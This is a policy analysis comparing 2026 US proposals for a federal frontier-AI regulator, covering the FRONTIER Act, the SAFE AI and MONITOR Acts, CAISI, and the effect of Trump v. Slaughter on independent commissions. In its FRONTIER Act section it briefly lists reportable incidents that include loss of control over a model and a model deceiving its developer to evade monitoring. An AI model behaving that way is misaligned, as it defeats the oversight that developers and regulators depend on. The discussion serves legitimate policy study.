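In 2026 the government had both overlapping authority and a gap in the law. The NSA and CAISI could each test a model for hacking abilities, and a coordinator with the president's support could have divided the work between them. But when Commerce wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June, it had to stretch export law because no statute covered a model's release, and a coordinator could not have supplied one.

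Washington already has several coordinators for AI. In 2020, Congress provided for the National AI Initiative Office in OSTP, mainly to support research. The newest coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have given large developers a year after enactment to arrange their first audit. A White House body can evidently move faster than a statute when companies are willing. But the Force has no statutory power to punish a developer that misses the deadline, while the July bill would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for skipping the audit.

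### From four options to one

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for the most extreme AI risks, such as help in making biological weapons. They suggested that oversight could go to a committee of several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Their model for the committee was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Besides coordinating agencies, that group can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block the deal.

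By December the senators had chosen the Commerce Department. With Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office there, led by an under secretary nominated by the White House, MeriTalk reported. The office would have evaluated models for national security risks, and developers could not have deployed risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The bill expired when that Congress ended, two weeks after its introduction.

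Most later bills also named Commerce. A dash in this table means that the bill's published text or descriptions mention no such provision.

| Bill | Host department | Developers covered | Main powers | Funding | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Commerce | Frontier developers | Evaluations, security standards, ban on deploying risky models | – | – |
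| AI Risk Evaluation Act, by Hawley and Blumenthal (September 2025) | Energy | Those that train with more than 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory testing | – | – |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Commerce, through CAISI | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, outside audits | $100 million a year for three years, plus license fees | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
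| AI Security and Innovation Act (June 2026) | Commerce, through CAISI | None under compulsion | Voluntary testing | $20 million | – |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce | Three tiers, by computing, revenue and spending | Incident reports, outside assessments, suspension orders | Registration fees only | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Commerce, in an Office of AI Security | Frontier developers, with outside evaluations above $5 billion in annual revenue | Evaluations, power to block dangerous models | – | Leaves stronger laws in place |
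| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Commerce | Frontier developers | Safety plans, incident reports, emergency stops | – | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act, by Schiff (2026) | Commerce | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | – | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Lieu and Moran bill | Homeland Security | Developers of powerful frontier models | Compulsory "kill switch", shutdown orders | – | – |

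None of these bills would create a coordinating office.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most useful to examine because it is a full legal text. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it imposes heavier duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

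The July bill adds up three years of revenue, so a company averaging $1.7 billion a year would pass the revenue test for the top tier. Faisal describes the November threshold as $5 billion in annual revenue. If Trahan intended that change, the revised bill could require outside evaluations of fewer companies.

Under the July bill, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time it is released and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed company to judge whether those plans are good enough, with a report at least every six months. The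 government would not have to test any models itself.

The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

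The bill provides few measures between a report and a suspension. A very large developer must explain how it will respond to the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor must give an opinion on that response. But the bill text on Trahan's website gives the government no clear power to order a repair when a weakness is serious but not yet an imminent danger. It also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the law.

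### The office behind the bill

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would carry out most of the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans, a licensing system for assessors and criteria for judging changes to models, and to set up two reporting systems.

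That is a very short time. In 2022 Congress ordered CISA, which already existed, to write a rule on reporting cyberattacks, and that rule is still not in force. The July bill authorizes no money beyond fees from large developers, and those fees may cover only the cost of registering them, so appropriators would have to provide the rest.

The under secretary would also be weak within the department. The secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which the National Cyber Director needs. The technical office would only advise on suspending a model, even provisionally. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary first but could act without the under secretary's agreement.

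### The June controls under the July bill

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on June 12, Commerce could have suspended Anthropic's models under a law written for that purpose instead of through export controls. It would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order and send it to four congressional committees by June 15. To go beyond the provisional order, Commerce would have needed written findings that the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably have disputed those findings, because it considered the weaknesses minor.

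Anthropic's fastest remedy would have been to ask the secretary to lift the order. If it had asked on the first day, the secretary would have had until June 26 to answer, which is the day Commerce actually relaxed the controls. A decision after a formal hearing might not have come until July 12. Until a final order was issued, courts could have reviewed the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The new procedure might not have restored access sooner, but it would have put the government's reasons on record.

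The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed it. This would settle which agency can stop a model over such a risk, but Commerce could still issue an ordinary export control and give a different reason. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

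Anthropic later proposed something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that its draft would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Several parts of the government have pressed Anthropic at once, so it has an obvious interest in dealing with only one. The idea may still be sound, but that interest is a reason to look closely at how high the thresholds are.

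### The November revisions

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with full text to follow. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. By early December, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act.

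The largest change concerns state law. The June draft's three-year override would have applied even to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, Mollenkamp reported. The July bill narrowed the override to state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks, but dropped the time limit. None of the three bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the SAFE AI Act leaves room for states "to set safeguards of their own".

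The November versions may win Democratic votes, but they give developers less relief from overlapping rules than the July bill. The July bill would have replaced parts of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with one federal system. Under the November versions, a developer could have to satisfy the new federal office and all three states.

The three bills differ most in what happens when the government is slow. MONITOR requires approval before a model is released, so an understaffed office would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The July FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless the secretary stops it, so an understaffed office would be more likely to miss a dangerous one. The FDA took twenty years to review the AquAdvantage salmon, which shows how long required approval can take. A licensing law would therefore need deadlines for the regulator as well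 as for developers.

### Testing in Energy, shutdowns in Homeland Security

The bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is based on the view that Congress does not yet know what rules to write. The Energy Department would set up a mandatory testing program within 90 days of enactment, and noncompliance would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), describes the aim as "data-driven options for managing emerging risks".

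The department would then have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the recommendation could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, also welcomes the bill's treatment of nationalization as a possible way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that the bill would "put a little more process around it". The bill's compulsory tests would fill an important gap, because developers can currently refuse to give CAISI a model. But Congress, which has had trouble passing even one AI law, would have to pass a second to turn the findings into lasting rules.

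The bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran takes almost the opposite approach, starting with the power to shut a model down. To use that power well, Homeland Security would need reliable information, either from its own testers or from CAISI, the NSA or the Energy Department. A shutdown would also be hard to enforce once a developer had published a model's weights, since users could run their own copies.

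### Putting CAISI into law

The most modest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June. It would write CAISI into law without giving it power over developers. The commerce secretary would appoint a director within three months of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026).

CAISI has about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The bill would raise this to $20 million. Members wanted more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by appropriators. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that on that budget CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

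A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but CAISI's main problem in June was a lack of influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce restricted it, and that its findings had little effect on the decision. Even with a statute, the center could not make the White House consider its findings. ONCD's statute has not guaranteed its director a hearing there.

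However, money and access can give a testing body influence without legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is larger and better funded than CAISI, also cannot regulate. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities it found and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the lists are an imperfect measure of its work.

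The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have changed CAISI far more. It authorized $100 million a year and moved the center out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would have licensed the companies that audit large developers. Transformer notes that developers would have had to hire an auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The sponsors' July bill gives the licensing job to the new under secretary and does not mention CAISI.

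### Whether sponsors chose their own committees' departments

Members might favor a department that their own committees oversee, and the FRONTIER Act fits this pattern. Four of its five sponsors (Trahan, Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Peters) sit on Energy and Commerce, which oversees the Commerce Department. The July bill would also send emergency orders to Energy and Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and both Judiciary committees, but not to House Science, even though the House also referred the bill there.

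The other bills don't fit this pattern. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, though both sit on the Senate's homeland security committee and neither sits on its energy committee. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran are not on House Homeland Security. None of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act sits on Energy and Commerce or Science, and Beyer said they were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". Of the four senators behind the 2024 framework, only Jerry Moran sat on Commerce.

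The choice of department does not determine which committee gets the bill. The Senate sent Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to its Commerce Committee rather than its energy committee. Even the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a good reason to choose the Commerce Department apart from their committee seats, since CAISI and the export control bureau were already there.

### Comparing the host departments

| Department | What it offers | What could distort the work |
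|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI's testers and agreements with developers, export licensing | A mission to promote economic growth |
| Energy | National laboratories, supercomputers, nuclear expertise | Its own supercomputing partnership with AI companies |
| Homeland Security | CISA's contacts with companies that run vital services | Competition from border security and disasters, CISA's staff losses |
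| Defense | The NSA, knowledge of military uses | Its interests as a buyer of AI, its dispute with Anthropic |

According to Transformer, some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State because Commerce's mission could conflict with safety. The concern is reasonable, given the Atomic Energy Commission's history of promoting the industry it regulated. But Commerce has not always protected the AI industry. It restricts sales of American chips, and in June it took the harshest action the government had yet attempted against a model.

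Most of the known interference with CAISI, including Collin Burns's removal and the reported halt to its public assessments, came from the White House. The White House could put the same pressure on an office in Energy or Homeland Security. A statute that required publication would protect CAISI more than moving it to another department. The July FRONTIER Act does some of this by requiring the secretary to publish final suspension orders, with sensitive details removed.

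Moving the work would also take time and lose staff. CAISI has technical staff who already know the developers, and the government struggles to recruit such people. Defense One (2026) reported that the Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025 to hire cyber talent, had brought in only ten employees by late May. Energy has the strongest claim among the alternatives, especially for testing nuclear risks, but its laboratories could do that testing for an office in Commerce.

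Trahan's own argument for Commerce, made in September, was that the bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", and not inside the national security agencies. That is a good reason to keep the decisions in a civilian department, but an office in Commerce would still have to get knowledge of foreign hackers from the NSA.

### One more claimant

A lead office reduces overlap only if other agencies give up some authority. Congress left every agency's authority intact when it created ONCD. The July FRONTIER Act would take away other agencies' power to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill would not end the NSA's classified tests or CAISI's voluntary ones. Commerce could have two offices working on frontier models, while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA still ran the separate process that Trump ordered in June.

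Reporting could have the same problem. If hackers stole a model's weights, the developer would have 72 hours to report the theft to the under secretary. It might also have to report to CISA under the pending cybersecurity rule and, if its shares trade publicly, to the SEC. The White House's Super Intelligence Force also wants incident reports. The July bill lets state attorneys general receive copies of the federal reports but has no similar provision for CISA. A clause letting developers file one report for both agencies would be fairly easy to add now, before each has built its own system.

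The old coordinating committee for biotechnology lacked the power to decide which agency should regulate Oxitec's mosquito, and none of these bills would give the new office that power over AI. They would let Commerce regulate developers without specifying whether it or the NSA should run a particular test, or what happens when their results differ. The president could settle such disputes without legislation, but a later president could reopen them. Congress could instead use the bill to name the agency responsible for each test and require the others to share their findings.

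The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to filling the legal gap that the June export controls exposed, but it provides almost no money. The June draft included funding but no power to suspend a model. Combining the two would give Commerce a much stronger office than CAISI is now, though the office would still answer to a secretary whom the president can fire.

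## An independent AI regulator

The strongest kind of central body would be an independent commission, with several members who sit outside the cabinet departments and have their own power to license, inspect and penalize AI developers. Scholars have proposed central bodies for AI since at least 2014. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the legal protection that had made such commissions independent of the president.

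### From advice to approval

The idea began with a proposal for a much weaker body, in Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). The paper starts with complaints that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. The highway safety agency lacked the expertise to check the cars' software, so it asked NASA to do it, and NASA's engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo, a law professor, doubted that NASA could keep doing this as robots and driverless cars spread.

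Calo therefore proposed a small commission of engineers and policy experts. It would direct money to research and advise agencies, courts and legislators on robots and AI, but it would not write rules for industry. Calo called a full enforcement body at that stage "deeply inadvisable". *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied that the history of other bureaucracies gave reason to doubt Calo's good intentions. The suspicion was fair, since Calo also saw the commission as the beginnings of an agency that might eventually regulate.

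*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposes an independent agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Developers seeking certification would submit their source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. They would have a reason to apply because anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence in court. Without certification, a victim could recover full damages from any company that had developed, sold or operated the system, with no need to prove negligence.

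If an uncertified warehouse robot injured workers, causing $10 million in damages, and its developer was bankrupt, the company that sold the robot could owe the full amount, even if it had been careful. Sellers would therefore have good reason to insist on certified products. If the robot had been certified, workers who proved negligence could claim compensation from a fund run by the agency, but only if every company involved was insolvent.

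*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) went further and proposed requiring approval before sale for the most dangerous algorithms, which would leave most software unregulated. Its sample standard for driverless cars was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. If such accidents happen randomly at a steady rate, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet that standard. Few companies could do that before selling a car, so approval would probably have to begin with limited uses. Tutt allowed for this, suggesting that an agency might approve an algorithm only for use on highways.

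R Street Institute (2023) lists another early call for a new agency, from the economist Anton Korinek in 2021.

### Congress takes up the idea

The release of ChatGPT led witnesses to raise the idea in Congress. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. A month later the executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that a new agency to license AI might be necessary.

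Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats, introduced a bill that May to create a five-member commission on digital platforms. The bill updated one Bennet had introduced in 2022 and added language to cover AI. The commission could have written rules for platforms, investigated them and fined them. But its authority would have covered only companies that ran platforms, so it would probably have had trouble regulating a developer that had trained a dangerous model but not yet offered it to anyone.

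Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed regulating models more directly in a September 2023 outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It called for an "independent oversight body" to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

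Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill the two senators introduced in 2025 instead assigned compulsory testing to the Energy Department and postponed the choice of a permanent regulator.

None of the main frontier-AI bills of 2026 would create an independent commission, but several include powers like those Tutt wanted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models. Members of Congress have become more willing to let the government block a model, but they mostly want an existing department to do it.

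### Pooling the experts

One argument for a central agency is that few people in government understand the technology. CAISI has about 30 staff. If they were spread evenly over eleven agencies, each agency would have fewer than three, too few to test a frontier model properly. Tutt adds that what one agency learns about algorithms in cars may never reach another agency dealing with the same algorithms in drones.

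Supporters of existing regulators answer that regulating AI also requires knowledge of the field where it is used. A specialist in medical devices, for example, knows which errors in a scan a doctor would catch and which could kill a patient. At the hearing where Altman called for a new agency, IBM's Christina Montgomery said that existing regulators already had authority in their fields, and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that existing agencies, recalls and lawsuits can handle most harms from AI. IBM sells AI to businesses and had an interest in avoiding a license, while Altman may have had an interest in a license that smaller rivals would struggle to get.

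Scherer, who favored a new agency, warned that experts hired for one generation of AI may not understand the next. The agency would have to keep recruiting people whom AI companies also want to hire. A federal rule can also take so long to write that the product it covers is obsolete before the rule is finished.

Agencies are short of experts, but that does not by itself justify moving legal power. In the Toyota case, the highway safety agency borrowed NASA's engineers and kept its own authority over cars. A larger CAISI could similarly lend AI testers to the FDA or a bank regulator, with each agency keeping its authority. Tutt's case for a single regulator therefore also depends on showing that existing agencies lack authority over something important.

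### The model or its uses

Tutt finds that gap in algorithms that fall under more than one agency. If one algorithm both drives a car and flies a plane, two agencies might regulate it differently. Tutt considers this inconsistent, but the difference may be sensible because a car, unlike a plane, can pull over when its software fails.

Many harms from AI arise from how it is used. In April 2023 the FTC, the EEOC, the CFPB and the Justice Department issued a joint statement that existing laws applied to automated systems, and Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was no exemption for AI. Lending discrimination, for example, is illegal whether the lender uses a language model or a clerk.

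That answer does not work for a model whose abilities are dangerous before anyone builds a product on it. No statute covers the release of such a model, so the Commerce Department resorted to export controls in June.

The gap is therefore a much stronger argument for a regulator of frontier models than for a regulator of all AI. A narrower agency would also avoid some of the difficulty of defining AI. Scherer thought that definition important enough that legislators should ratify the agency's version. But Congress would still have to decide which models count as frontier models.

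### The Atomic Energy Commission

Defenders of a central agency also say that the public would know whom to blame when regulation fails. The Atomic Energy Commission is a useful test of this claim because it was in charge of nearly all nuclear technology. Congress created the commission in 1946, with five civilian members, to take over the Army's nuclear program. A 1954 law then required it both to encourage private nuclear power and to ensure that the industry was safe.

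The commission had the concentrated expertise that advocates of an AI regulator want, but its two jobs conflicted. The division developing new reactors also controlled much of the safety research. By the late 1960s its managers were giving priority to a new type of reactor, while researchers complained that safety work on existing designs was underfunded.

A dispute over emergency cooling made the conflict public. If a pipe broke, a reactor depended on backup water to keep its fuel from melting. In small-scale tests around the end of 1970, most of the water failed to reach the simulated core. The commission issued temporary safety standards in 1971, and environmental groups challenged them. At hearings beginning in January 1972, engineers from the government's own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards. The commission adopted stricter ones at the end of 1973.

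In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and weapons production.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC despite the separation. It also thought that five commissioners could not manage the agency well and recommended a single administrator. President Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its chair more power. More recent critics have instead called the NRC too cautious, and a 2024 law required it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

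This history is a strong argument against asking one AI agency to both promote and police the industry. It is weaker evidence against central regulators in general, because Congress responded by creating another one rather than dividing reactor safety among several agencies. A commission that only regulated AI would not have conflicting duties under its statute, though its staff would still depend on developers for much of their information.

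### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Tutt's preferred design was closer to the CFPB, which opened in July 2011 with powers taken from seven agencies. Tutt relies on a 2008 article by Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, then both law professors, who argued that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but cared more about keeping banks profitable, while the FTC had the motivation but not the authority. A single agency could have both. AI has a similar mismatch, since CAISI knows how to test models but has no power to compel developers, and the export control bureau has that power only where there is an export.

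By early 2025 the CFPB counted about $21 billion in refunds, canceled debts and other relief for consumers. But other enforcers were still necessary. In 2015, after newspaper reports, the Los Angeles city attorney sued Wells Fargo because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The following year the bank agreed to pay $185 million, with the largest penalty going to the CFPB and the rest to the city and county and another federal bank regulator.

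Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from politics by allowing the president to fire its director only for cause and by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on firing the director in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, as Ballotpedia notes, but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

In February 2025 Russell Vought, the head of OMB and acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, ordered the bureau's staff to stop nearly all work. In April the administration tried to dismiss almost 1,500 of the bureau's about 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the layoffs. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. The bureau still existed, and most of its statute was unchanged.

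Congress had put so much federal consumer finance work in one place that one official could interrupt most of it. Tutt conceded that concentrated authority risks capture by the industry, but thought the alternative was more likely to be "incoherence and inaction". Tutt also quoted an argument that two agencies are harder to capture than one, which is a reason to let other agencies keep some power even if a new one leads.

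Dividing power among federal agencies offers less protection when one president controls them all. The EEOC and the CFPB are separate agencies, but both moved away from disparate-impact cases in 2025. State attorneys general and private lawsuits are a better backup because the president does not control state officials or private plaintiffs. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework included both. This makes preempting state law riskier, since it would remove some of the enforcers best placed to act if a federal AI regulator stopped working.

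### What the Supreme Court decided

For decades, Congress let the president remove members of many commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming that they had done anything wrong, and Slaughter sued.

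In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who use it. The Court found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues in federal court. It wrote that any agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's commands against private parties.

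Roberts also argued that the old system had not made agencies independent of politics, because freeing them from the president tended to give Congress more influence over them. This is consistent with Clinton and colleagues' survey, in which officials at independent commissions reported that Congress had more influence relative to the president than officials elsewhere did. The survey was done under the old rule, so a new AI commission might not show the same pattern.

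Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and left many questions open. She predicted that "chaos will follow" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same article, Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and said the ruling could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

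The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of agencies are now precarious. The Court's reasoning would almost certainly cover an AI commission that licensed, inspected and fined developers, so the president could fire its members at will.

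The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. An AI regulator could not easily claim such a tradition. Putting it inside the Federal Reserve would probably not help, because the CFPB's director lost protection even though the CFPB is formally part of the Federal Reserve System.

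### What independence can still mean

Calo's advisory commission, the weakest of these proposals, now has the best chance of keeping its legal independence. The Supreme Court left room for bodies that investigate and provide information for Congress without enforcing the law. Congress might therefore be able to create an office that tests models, publishes the results and reports to Congress, with members the president can't fire. The office would be much safer legally if developers took part voluntarily. If it could block a release or order a company to submit a model, courts would probably decide that it held executive power.

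A regulator with those powers could still be harder to control than an office under one secretary. The Senate could confirm its members, and members who disagreed could publish dissents. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for important decisions.

Those rules can protect a minority, but they can also stop the agency. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act. The president fires the two members from the other party and nominates nobody. The remaining three can do nothing, and the result depends on what the law allows in the meantime:

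| If the law says | Without enough members |
|---|---|
| Developers need approval before release | No new covered model can be released |
| Developers may release unless the commission objects | Every new model can be released |

In the first case, AI companies would have a strong reason to press the president to fill the seats. In the second, the delay would mostly hurt members of the public who might not know about a danger. Such a shutdown is a realistic risk. Trump fired two EEOC commissioners in January 2025, leaving the agency without a quorum until October. During that time it could not vote on new policy, although staff continued to handle individual complaints.

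Congress can make some of a commissioner's duties mandatory, such as publishing test results within 30 days or giving written reasons for rejecting a model. A court could enforce those duties no matter who appointed the members. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal and Hawley framework could also give a regulator some independence from the companies it licensed, and *Slaughter* does not forbid that independence.

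The ruling makes it riskier for Congress to give a commission broad power and expect it to stay nonpartisan. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back. Democrats who create a strong AI regulator in January would be giving much of its power to Trump, and later to presidents of either party. The same would be true of an office in Commerce, so this is more a reason to limit the regulator's powers carefully than to put them in a particular place.

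### The overlap that would remain

A new agency would license AI models, but other regulators would not automatically lose their authority over products built on those models. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, points out that creating an AI agency would mean either moving duties from existing agencies or having them work together.

| Existing authority | What would probably stay | Overlap with a new AI regulator |
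|---|---|---|
| FDA | Review of medical software | An update to a licensed model might need a second review as part of a device |
| Highway safety agency | Vehicle recalls | Both could investigate a crash caused by a model |
| FTC | Cases about deceptive claims | Both could act on false statements about a model's safety |
| Financial regulators | Examinations and lending law | Both could demand records about the model behind a loan decision |
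| EEOC | Employment discrimination cases | Little, unless the license covers discrimination |
| Export control bureau | Licenses for foreign transfers | A model approved for Americans might still need an export license |
| NSA | Classified testing | Both could test the same hacking abilities |

Tutt gives two answers to this problem. In one passage, Tutt suggests that other agencies could keep primary jurisdiction over specific technologies while the new one supplied central expertise, which would leave most of the overlap shown in the table. In another, Tutt says the new agency should have "ultimate authority" over algorithmic safety in any product. Congress would then have to amend the laws behind the FDA, the highway safety agency and others, which would involve every committee that oversees them.

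Earlier transfers of power were incomplete too. The CFPB took over consumer protection examinations for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, but smaller banks kept their old examiners, and the FTC kept its power over many nonbank lenders. Even the Atomic Energy Commission did not regulate X-ray machines.

A well-written statute could still reduce duplication by letting the AI regulator test a model's general abilities once and share its findings. The FDA could then concentrate on whether a tool for reading medical scans built on that model was accurate. It would still need to test the finished tool, because a model that is safe from misuse by hackers can be bad at finding tumors.

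AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that licensing could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcement that agencies can already carry out. A developer might also argue that because it has a license, the FTC or a court should not act against it. Scherer's plan would partly allow this, since certification would make a developer harder to sue. Congress could instead specify that a license is no defense under other laws. That would preserve other enforcers' authority but give developers less reason to support a new regulator.
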